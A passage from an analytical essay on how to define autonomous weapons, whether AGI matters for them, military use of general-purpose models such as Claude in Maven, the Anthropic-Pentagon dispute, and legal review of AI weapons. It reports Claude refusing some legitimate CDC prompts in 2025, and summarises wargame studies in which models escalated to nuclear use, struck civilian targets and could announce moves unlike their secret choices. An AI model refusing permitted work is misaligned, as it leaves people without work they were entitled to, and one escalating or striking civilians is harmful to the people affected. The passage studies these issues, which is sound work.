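This charge is fair against definitions that require learning, but Taddeo and Blanchard's definition doesn't require it. A weapon must be able to change its internal states, which a loitering munition arguably does when it switches from searching to diving. The definition says only that a weapon "may" be able to change its transition rules. In computer science, "agent" can also mean simply any program that senses its surroundings and acts. Lundgren and Wood reply in part that Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers on autonomous weapons assume that the systems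 keep learning, but that is a reason to criticize those papers rather than the definition. The charge of prejudice fits China's list better, because its fourth characteristic describes a weapon that nobody could lawfully use even if it never learned anything.

### A definition in modules

Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition to which people can add terms as needed, rather than a better single definition. They first define autonomous systems as machine-based systems that can, without human input at the time, find and carry out the steps towards a goal set by a person. They then add the ability to identify, select and engage targets, which gives a base definition of autonomous weapons. It is close to the American one, except that "machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and "if properly functioning" means that the drone with the broken sensor still counts.

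The modules then narrow it. Applied to the radar-hunting munition, the method works like this:

| Step | What the drafter adds | The definition so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base definition | A machine-based weapon that, when in working order, identifies, selects and engages targets after activation with no human input at the time |
| 2 | Level of autonomy | The same weapon, with fixed programming that it cannot change |
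| 3 | Functions | It finds, tracks and attacks by itself, while people choose the search area and assess the damage |
| 4 | Target class | It attacks radars and does not seek out people |
| 5 | Lethality | Its designers meant it to destroy equipment, although an attack may kill the radar's crew |

To describe a weapon's functions, Lundgren and Wood suggest the military's own breakdown of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. This is useful because autonomy can be much more troubling at one stage than at another. A machine that follows a target that a person has chosen raises fewer problems than one that finds the target and hands it to a person to follow. Further modules cover whether the weapon moves, whether it works in a swarm, and whether it uses explosives, electronic jamming, cyberattacks or propaganda. The swarm-directing model would need different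 modules from the munition, starting with the level of autonomy.

In its primer, UNIDIR had similarly recommended that states first describe all autonomous weapons, then identify the applications that worry them, and only then decide what to do about those. It suspected that some governments resisted a broad definition because they feared it would cast doubt on weapons they already had. The US directive partly follows this approach by defining autonomous weapons broadly, then exempting some supervised defences against incoming attacks from the senior review it requires for others.

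The modular approach makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't remove them. A treaty needs a fixed text, so states would have to agree on particular modules, and a government that wanted to protect a weapon could ask for a module that excluded it. Lundgren and Wood also leave the step on autonomy unfinished. They write it as "autonomy of level n" and leave the drafters to supply the scale, which would restart the old argument about "automated" and "autonomous". They ask everyone involved to be open about the political aims behind a preferred definition, which scholars might manage but arms negotiators seldom have a reason to do.

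### The case for a demanding definition

Defenders of demanding definitions can reply that the standard view leaves out what is new. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, and its spread to other navies caused little alarm. A definition that covers both that gun and a swarm that works out its own plan cannot explain why governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva only in 2014.

There is some evidence that the weapons themselves are changing. Sari observes that militaries have so far used automated guns mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more environments. Roff found an early sign of this change in her database of 284 deployed weapon systems from five leading arms-exporting countries. She coded each system for about 20 capabilities, which she grouped under three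 headings: moving by itself, identifying targets, and "self-determination", which covers setting goals, planning and communicating. Most smart weapons scored high on movement and target identification, but few had any self-determination. She expected newer systems to need more of it because militaries wanted to give them "vaguer tasks".

Function-based definitions identify weapons by abilities that were already common in 2016. The more demanding definitions require abilities that were rare then, and a definition limited to those would direct attention to the systems that people understand least. It can also make sense to define something that does not yet exist. Lundgren and Wood themselves think that weapons that learn in the field deserve their own definition, so that states can ban them in advance.

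This is a good argument for treating some autonomous weapons differently, but a weaker one for saying that the others are not autonomous, because a simple machine that fires at the wrong object also does so without a person. It also doesn't justify the British wording. If vague orders and learning are the concern, a drafter can name them directly. An examiner can check how specific a weapon's orders are, or whether its software changes during use, much more easily than whether the weapon has "understanding".

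### Distance from AGI

None of the nine definitions mentions AGI. The function-based ones don't require it, since the Phalanx qualifies with no general abilities. The intelligence-based ones are much closer to AGI because they include abilities that also appear in tests of general intelligence. Understanding a person's intent and choosing among courses of action resemble the theory of mind and planning on which Hendrycks and colleagues score a model. Learning from the environment after deployment is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

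In its primer, UNIDIR expected robust recognition of human intent to remain unsolved for some time, but current models already routinely infer what a user probably wants from a loosely worded request and choose how to do it. The swarm-directing model, which receives a broad goal and makes its own plan, would arguably meet the British definition of 2017 if behaviour is enough to establish understanding. Somebody who shares Maudlin's doubts about judging minds by behaviour could still say that the model understands nothing. A government that used the 2017 definition today could therefore classify the same weapon as autonomous or not.

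A weapon could meet one of these definitions without being generally intelligent. A combat program that kept learning during a battle could satisfy China's condition on evolution even if it could only fight. A general-purpose model that can write a legal brief and prove a theorem would fail that condition if it could not learn after release.

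## Applying the tests to military systems

Tests of general intelligence and definitions of autonomous weapons give very different results for the four example systems. In the table below, the ability score refers to the 100-point test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and skill acquisition means learning ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The function-based definition comes from the US directive, and the intelligence-based one comes from the British doctrine of 2017. The entries for the two models assume a frontier model of late 2026. Nobody has given these tests to a missile or a naval gun, so the entries for the munition and the ship defence are inferences from how they work.

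| System | Ability score | Skill acquisition | Autonomous weapon by function? | Autonomous by intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition | Close to 0 | Fails | Yes | No |
| Ship defence in automatic mode | Close to 0 | Fails | Yes | No |
| Target-proposing model, with a person approving each target | Probably above 57 | Up to 100%, depending on the harness | No | No |
| Swarm-directing model | Probably above 57 | Up to 100%, depending on the harness | Yes | Arguably |

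### Reasons for the verdicts

The radar-hunting munition cannot read a question, solve an equation or hold a conversation, so it would score almost nothing for ability. It also fails at skill acquisition, because engineers programmed in all its information about radars before launch and it cannot learn anything else. It still meets the function-based definition, because it selects a particular radar in its search area and dives on it without human approval. Under the British definition it is automated, because it follows preset rules and cannot understand why a commander wants the radar destroyed.

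The ship defence gets the same four results. It may react to an incoming missile faster than any sailor could, and would then rank high for performance on DeepMind's grid, but only in the narrow column. If the crew keeps the decision to fire, the result of the function-based test is less certain. The US definition depends on what a weapon "can" do, and the crew could switch the gun to automatic at any moment. Of the intelligence-based definitions, only Taddeo and Blanchard's, which requires a change of internal states, might cover the gun or the munition.

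The target-proposing model does far better on the tests of intelligence. The best current models would probably beat GPT-5's ability score, and they have mastered ARC Prize's games when given a suitable harness. But the target-proposing model is not an autonomous weapon by function, because a person decides on every target and the model has no means of attack. It doesn't meet the British definition either, because it depends on a person's decision even if it understands what the commander wants. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is harder to apply, because the model identifies targets by itself but exerts no physical force. It could qualify only as part of a larger system that includes a weapon.

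The swarm-directing model could use the same trained model and would then get the same test scores. It meets the function-based definition because it has armed drones and nobody approves its targets. It arguably also meets the British definition because it works from a broad goal, but this depends on judging understanding by behaviour. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a human counterpart called mission command, which many Western militaries favour. Leaders state their intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The swarm-directing model would take the place of a subordinate.

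General intelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be an autonomous weapon. The munition and the ship defence are autonomous weapons without it. Even a model with a perfect ability score would not be an autonomous weapon if it only gave a person a list of targets to consider, so the conclusion holds even if present models, including the target-proposing one, are not generally intelligent.

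The verdict on the target-proposing model assumes that the person really decides. Wood and colleagues report concerns that decision support systems worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, and action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing. Hepworth and colleagues add that even a system that only combines sensor data into a single picture, without recommending anything, can influence a commander's decision. An officer who approved every target within seconds would arguably satisfy the wording of the US definition while contributing almost nothing to the decision. This is a weakness of function-based definitions, but a test of the model's intelligence would not expose it, because the problem lies in what the officer does. A more capable model might make the problem worse, since people have less reason to check a system that is usually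 right.

### The model, the harness, the weapon or the network

The table of verdicts combines ability scores, which describe a model (usually with some harness), and the US definition, which applies to a weapon system. In a modern military, one attack may involve several sensors, programs, weapons and people, so an examiner has to decide which of them to classify.

Suppose a general-purpose model searches drone footage for rocket launchers. When it finds one, another program sends the coordinates to a missile, which flies there and explodes. Commanders ordered the search, but nobody approves the individual attack.

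| What the examiner classifies | Generally intelligent? | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Perhaps | No, because it only produces text |
| The model in a harness that accepts footage and returns coordinates | No, because it can do only one task | No, because it cannot attack anything |
| The missile alone | No | No, because it flies to a point that it did not choose |
| The model, its harness and the missile | No, because together they do only one task | Yes |
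| The whole network, including the commanders | Yes, because people are | Yes, if the commanders named only a type of target |

None of the components is an autonomous weapon by itself, but together they select and engage targets without a person. A government could therefore present the missile for inspection, leave out the model and truthfully report that the missile does not select targets. The text that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 makes this harder because it covers technologies "operating together". But this wording may leave it unclear where the system ends, as Sari warned.

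Adding the commanders makes the question about intelligence trivial, since any organization with people in it is generally intelligent. But the question about autonomy depends on the commanders' orders. On the Geneva chair's reading, the network would fall outside the definition if the commanders had selected a particular battery of launchers, but not if they had only named launchers as a category.

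Real systems can be just as hard to divide up. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform made by the data company Palantir that combines information from satellites, radars, social media and other sources. Some of its models detect and track vehicles in images, others search text for intelligence about hostile actors, and users can ask questions in plain English. Someone typing questions may see a single general system where an engineer might see a collection of narrower ones. Wood and colleagues also warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny, so an examiner would need to inspect the software itself.

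A harness, the software around a model, can restrict a general model to one narrow task, like the model in the example that can only return coordinates. The restricted model would score close to zero on a test of ability because it could not give its answers. It would still have its other abilities, though, and a technician could make them available again by rewriting the harness. By contrast, no new instructions would enable a radar-hunting munition to write a logistics report. A test of the restricted system therefore measures only what it can do with its current harness, which its owner could soon change.

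Tools can also give the same model more autonomy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, as a general-purpose language model that can carry out tasks without continuing direction when it has access to tools. Test scores for "Claude" would not show whether a military had given it tools.

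Government software can also hold back a capable model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said in September 2026 that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official said this was because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, lacked agents, programming access and a connection to the email inbox. This is one person's impression, and the platform used different models, but it suggests that a public benchmark score may overstate what soldiers can do with a model at work.

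### Military use of general-purpose models

Much of the public evidence about general-purpose models in military operations concerns Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an appeals court order that says Claude was first used in connection with "various military operations" in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

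Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes large amounts of classified data, incorporated Claude. The Washington Post reported that Maven provided real-time targeting and target prioritization for American operations in Iran (cited in McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). CBS News reported that Claude was used in the war after the government had ordered agencies to phase it out (cited in Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and insisted that people make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, 2026).

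Maven with Claude is the closest known counterpart to the target-proposing model, but it is less clear how much of the targeting Claude did itself. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries the BBC's reporting, describes Claude's work in Maven as analysis of intelligence data, which could mean anything from summarizing intercepted messages to ranking targets. People are said to make the final decisions, but it is also unclear how closely they check the software's output.

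Other general-purpose models have since replaced Claude in Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's side of a dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise the replacements. His comments are good evidence that soldiers use these models, but he did not say how accurately the models identify targets.

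Most of the evidence on planning concerns what the Pentagon wanted to buy. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. According to Biddle, the prototypes became the basis of AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. This shows that the military has such tools, but not that a general-purpose model has planned an operation.

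The evidence on drone control is weaker still. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Contractors have also partnered with leading AI companies. Fujimoto and Benz infer that frontier models will probably augment the existing tools, but this is a forecast, not a report of use, so the swarm-directing model remains hypothetical.

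### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for the kind of work the swarm-directing model did. Anthropic's terms were looser for military customers than for commercial ones. As of January 2026, the military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

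In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's deployment on GenAI.mil with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. His objection to autonomous weapons was thus about performance at a particular task. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance partly on principle, because it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

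The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that there was a considerable grey area around both prohibited uses. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block certain applications.

The complaint about grey areas is reasonable. Hepworth and colleagues find no universally accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and they treat autonomy as a spectrum. For example, a person might choose a target and send a drone towards it, with an AI system taking over only for the last part of the attack if the radio link fails. Some people would call that lethal autonomous warfare, and others a better guidance system. A contract could settle such cases by listing the functions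 the model may perform, but the parties would have to foresee those cases.

The worry about blocking is weaker as an objection to the contract terms. The court in California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. A model's training can still make it refuse requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Removing a clause from the contract would not by itself have changed how the model behaved.

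Neither side's terms depended on whether Claude was AGI. Anthropic allowed customers to use Claude to analyze intelligence but not to conduct lethal autonomous warfare. Claude would have had the same general abilities in both roles, so a ban on supplying "AGI" would have covered both uses or neither. Claude's generality did, however, make restrictions on use necessary. A company that does not want to supply an autonomous missile can decline to build one, but the maker of a general-purpose model has already built something that customers can try to use for the same purpose.

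On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude companies from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and the Pentagon made it under two laws.

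Courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

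At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges had already suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify treating Claude as a risk, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability was also one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. It is a good reason to prefer another supplier only if that supplier's model is more predictable.

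The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

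## Whether lawful attack requires general intelligence

Amodei objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough. He left open how capable a machine would have to be before a military could lawfully let it attack unsupervised. One answer is that it would need general intelligence, because the rules that protect civilians require a kind of judgement that narrow systems lack. If so, whether a system counts as AGI would help determine which weapons are lawful.

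### The argument and its corollary

The argument runs as follows:

1. Humanitarian law requires distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.
2. Where civilians are present, meeting these requirements takes judgement about context.
3. Such judgement requires general intelligence.
4. Narrow systems do not have general intelligence.
5. Therefore, narrow systems may not attack unsupervised where civilians are present.

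Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, made an early case for the second premise. In its example, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognize her fear and see that the children are playing, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. The report quotes Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, who held that people understand one another in ways that machines cannot, and that there are infinitely many situations in which lethal force is wrong. Proportionality is also hard to programme. An aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city would have to weigh his importance, which changes during a war, against the lives of people nearby, and a school bus might arrive at any moment. In *Taming the Terminator* (2025), Chang still questions whether AI weapons can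 follow these rules.

The third premise had official support. According to Human Rights Watch, the UK Ministry of Defence thought autonomous weapons would need some form of artificial intelligence to comply fully with the law, and defined true AI as a capacity to think like a human.

The argument suggests, but does not strictly imply, that an AGI weapon could be lawful. It makes general intelligence necessary for a lawful attack, not sufficient, and intelligent soldiers sometimes commit war crimes. John McGinnis, an American law professor, welcomed the prospect of a lawful AGI weapon. He advocated robotic weapons with "strong AI", meaning a general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, and expected them to make war less destructive.

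Human Rights Watch rejected the corollary for a different reason. It held that even a machine with human-like cognition would lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand people. The last claim has become less plausible, at least where the evidence is in writing. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which did not require evidence that it had emotions. But understanding a written story is easier than interpreting a scene through a drone's camera, and most of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues found in elementary problems were errors of visual perception.

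### The commander's judgement

The first premise is true, but it does not imply that the weapon must do the judging. The rule of precautions applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. Human Rights Watch quotes the Red Cross's commentary, which calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith for military commanders". The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian military doctrine that likewise gives responsibility, authority and accountability to the commander.

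A commander can therefore make the difficult judgments before launch, by choosing a place, a time and a type of target that leave none for afterwards. Human Rights Watch came close to accepting this in 2012. It classed the Phalanx and similar defences as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous, and said they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and shoot at munitions.

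However, a commander's knowledge goes out of date. The longer a weapon searches and the larger the area it covers, the harder it is to foresee what it will find.

### One munition in two places

Suppose a commander sends the radar-hunting munition after an enemy warship in an empty stretch of sea. The munition attacks only one type of military air-defence radar and ditches itself after 30 minutes. The commander then sends an identical munition over a city where the enemy has two radars of that type. One is in a deserted park and the other is on the roof of a block of flats with 40 residents.

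| Rule | Open sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Only enemy warships in the area carry this radar | Both radars are military objectives, but the flats are civilian |
| Proportionality | No civilians are likely to be near the ship | The expected harm depends on which radar transmits first |
| Precautions | Check for other shipping, and limit the area and search time | Confine the search to the park, or have a person confirm the target |

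At sea, the munition does not need to understand context, because the commander has already established that civilians are unlikely to be there. Over the city, it dives on whichever radar it detects first. If it is equally likely to strike either radar, and a strike on the roof would kill all 40 residents, the expected toll is 20 civilians. But the chance that it will strike the other radar and harm nobody cannot justify an attack that kills 40 people to destroy a single radar.

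Over the city, the munition mainly lacks information. A generally intelligent machine with only a radar receiver could not detect the residents either. A camera and a narrow program for counting people might help more than general intelligence, and confining the search to the park would remove the problem. The attack could then be lawful even though the city is full of civilians, so the argument's conclusion is too broad.

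The third premise is more plausible when the weighing has to happen during the attack. The radar might become far more important if friendly aircraft were about to fly within its range. A commander could set a fixed limit in advance, such as no attack if anyone is within 50 metres, but a strict limit would rule out some lawful attacks, and loosening it might permit unlawful ones. A machine that adjusted the limit itself would need a broad understanding of the battle.

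The type of target matters too. Lundgren and Wood point out that machines generally identify equipment more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant. A radar emits a distinctive signal, while an insurgent may dress like a civilian.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed a way for a machine to apply the law without general intelligence. His "ethical governor", as Human Rights Watch describes it, would check each attack in two steps. The first would be a set of yes-or-no tests of whether the law or the rules of engagement forbid the attack and whether the machine's orders require it. In the second, an algorithm would weigh the estimated chance of military success against the estimated damage to civilians. The machine could fire only if the attack passed both steps.

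Arkin compared autonomous weapons with human soldiers, who may be frightened, angry or anxious to save themselves. By this standard, a machine has to comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do, but it need not be perfect or think like a person. Arkin expected machines to do better, though he conceded it was too early to know whether his design would work. Human Rights Watch replied that no algorithm can make the value judgements that proportionality requires.

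Arkin's standard measures performance at a particular task, which examiners can test more directly than general intelligence, but it is difficult to choose what to compare that performance with. Courts judge a commander against a reasonable commander, not an average one, and an unlawful attack is still unlawful even if soldiers commit more of them. Examiners would also need results for each kind of situation, not just the total number of errors. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire on civilians in 10 of every 1,000 encounters and a machine does so in five. The machine saves lives overall, but all five errors might come from mistaking crutches for rifles, which would make every copy of the machine a particular danger to people on crutches.

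### Objections that apply at any level of intelligence

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if a machine followed the law perfectly. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* argues that letting machines decide to take life conflicts with human dignity, because an inanimate machine cannot understand the value of a life or the significance of its loss. Most definitions of AGI require competence, not consciousness, so becoming AGI would not answer this objection. The objection is strongest when a machine decides by itself that a particular person should die. It is weaker against the munition at sea, because the commander who chooses a warship as the target understands death, as does a person who aims a bomb.

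*Losing Humanity* also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a fully autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. The programmer could not predict everything the weapon might do, poor and displaced victims would rarely sue the manufacturer, and punishing the machine would satisfy nobody. The commander would usually avoid responsibility too, because commanders are liable for a subordinate's crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

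That last step treats the machine as a subordinate. If it is a weapon, the commander who launched it is the attacker and cannot blame it, just as someone who fires an inaccurate rocket at a town cannot blame the rocket. The accountability gap is still a concern when a commander could not reasonably have foreseen what the weapon would do. Greater intelligence could widen that gap, since a machine that finds its own solutions is harder to predict than one that dives on radars.

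Public opinion may also matter in law. The Martens Clause of 1899 protects people in war under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Arkin helped conduct a survey in which more than half the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, although he regarded the results as descriptive. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, a demand that an intelligent machine acting alone would not meet.

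### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the judgement of general-purpose models in simulated wars. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which eight copies of the same model ran rival countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested showed some escalation, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

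*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

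| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games with full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. A rule simulating accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and this rule caused both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

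GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

These games provide little evidence about whether a model could select targets lawfully. A player chooses a policy for a whole country, such as a limited nuclear strike, and never has to decide whether somebody in a video is carrying a rifle or a shovel. Payne's rules also reward aggression, because the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory and enough territory wins the game. Payne describes one of the two leaders to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The tournament had no human players for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive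 than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Rivera and colleagues warned against treating their own results as strong evidence of how such systems would act in general.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the earlier game to study targeting. Six copies of a model ran countries in an air war, with a menu of military, civilian and dual-use targets such as power stations. Across 90 simulations, all three models struck civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 an average of 0.90 times, out of as many as 252 actions. The options had names such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", so the models did not have to work out which targets were civilian. The study is therefore evidence that these older models would sometimes break the rule of distinction, but it does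 not measure how often they would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested legal compliance more directly, giving nine models 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. When a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied 31% to 38.5% of the time. Most violations occurred because a model failed to identify that a legal constraint applied.

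The small models can attempt many kinds of task, so generality alone does not produce sound legal judgement. Their results also matter because a drone that loses its radio link would have to rely on a model small enough to carry. But Li and colleagues report no scores for human officers, so the study does not show how the models compare with soldiers or whether 92% meets Arkin's standard. They also used three of the tested models as judges, including the two with the highest scores, although the judges had to follow checklists written by military lawyers. The scenarios were written, so they did not test whether the models could interpret raw footage.

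### Reviewing a general-purpose model

Reviewers can examine the radar-hunting munition's list of radars, its warhead and its search time, but they cannot list in advance everything a commander might ask the swarm-directing model to do. They could instead approve a particular configuration, for example one version of the model with specified software and drones, for attacks on armoured vehicles in open country. Any other use would need another review. Limiting approval in this way would make the review manageable but give up much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

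Small technical changes could matter as well. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. Reviewers therefore need to test the version soldiers will use, on the hardware that will run it. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour in Payne's games is a reason to test models under time pressure too.

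A government might also review a weapon's parts but not the combined system. Human Rights Watch describes an American precedent in the Predator, a surveillance drone that the military later armed with Hellfire missiles. Military lawyers reportedly concluded that the armed drone needed no new review because the drone and the missile had each passed one. A Red Cross guide, by contrast, calls for a review whenever a modification changes a weapon's function. By the guide's reasoning, connecting an approved model to approved drones should require a new review, because neither part alone could both choose a target and attack it.

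### Weapons that learn in the field

A weapon that keeps learning after its review may no longer behave as it did in the tests. Lundgren and Wood therefore think a weapon able to rewrite its own programming could not pass a review, and conclude that deploying one would be illegal. They add that it could violate Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids means of combat that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that such weapons "likely would be illegal".

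The more cautious wording is easier to defend. Article 36 obliges a state to assess a weapon, but it does not itself ban weapons that are hard to predict. The effect of learning also depends on what it can change. A munition that learned to correct for crosswinds would be no less discriminate than before, whereas one that added new signals to its list of targets might start attacking civilian radars. Engineers could also put limits outside the part that learns, such as a fixed list of targets, a geographic boundary or a small fuel tank. Reviewers could then test whether those limits hold whatever the weapon learns, instead of trying to predict what it will learn.

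This reply works best for simple limits, such as the limit a fuel tank puts on a drone's range. No comparable device stops a drone from learning a bad rule for telling fighters from civilians, so Lundgren and Wood's conclusion is probably right for weapons that learn whom to attack.

Lundgren and Wood's conclusion also makes it harder to argue that an AGI weapon could be lawful. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to store lasting memories, and Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. A weapon that kept learning in the field might do well by these criteria, but if it could revise its own rules for choosing targets, it would be the kind of weapon that Lundgren and Wood consider illegal. Its developers could freeze the software to pass a review, but that would remove one of the abilities that made it generally intelligent.

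### Weapon or combatant

A machine that could do everything a soldier does might seem more like a combatant than a weapon, but the law treats the two very differently. Combatants are members of a state's armed forces who have the right to take part in hostilities. They can surrender, become prisoners of war and stand trial for war crimes. A state must review a new weapon but not a new recruit, and a commander is more directly responsible for firing a weapon than for a subordinate's violation of the law. A government that called its machines combatants could therefore try to avoid the review and some of the blame.

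Lundgren and Wood argue that machines have so far only executed processes, while people make choices. They consider a human clone a full combatant, despite its artificial origin, because it could take responsibility for its choices.

Their base definition of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, does not mention responsibility. A future machine that could bear responsibility would still be a weapon under this definition, but their reasoning about clones suggests it should be a combatant.

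A model could score 100% on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues without anyone having reason to hold it legally responsible for an attack, because tests of AGI measure what a system can do. Under present law, an AGI that controlled armed drones would be part of a weapon, and the people who sent it to attack would be responsible for what it did.

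## Laws, orders and contracts that use the label

Several recent laws, orders and contracts use the label AGI or a similar one, though humanitarian law does not mention AGI. Some of these labels create or end duties, one starts a study, and one has so far changed only the words officials use. The table compares five cases.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
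| Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026 | A date in the act | Nobody has to | A committee studies advanced AI and AGI and reports to Congress | Starts a study |
| US executive order of September 2026 | Any system that an existing statute defines as AI | Each federal agency | Agencies call it "Super Intelligence" | Changes words |
| OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, as of October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | A panel of independent experts | Some payments and rights end | Ends duties |
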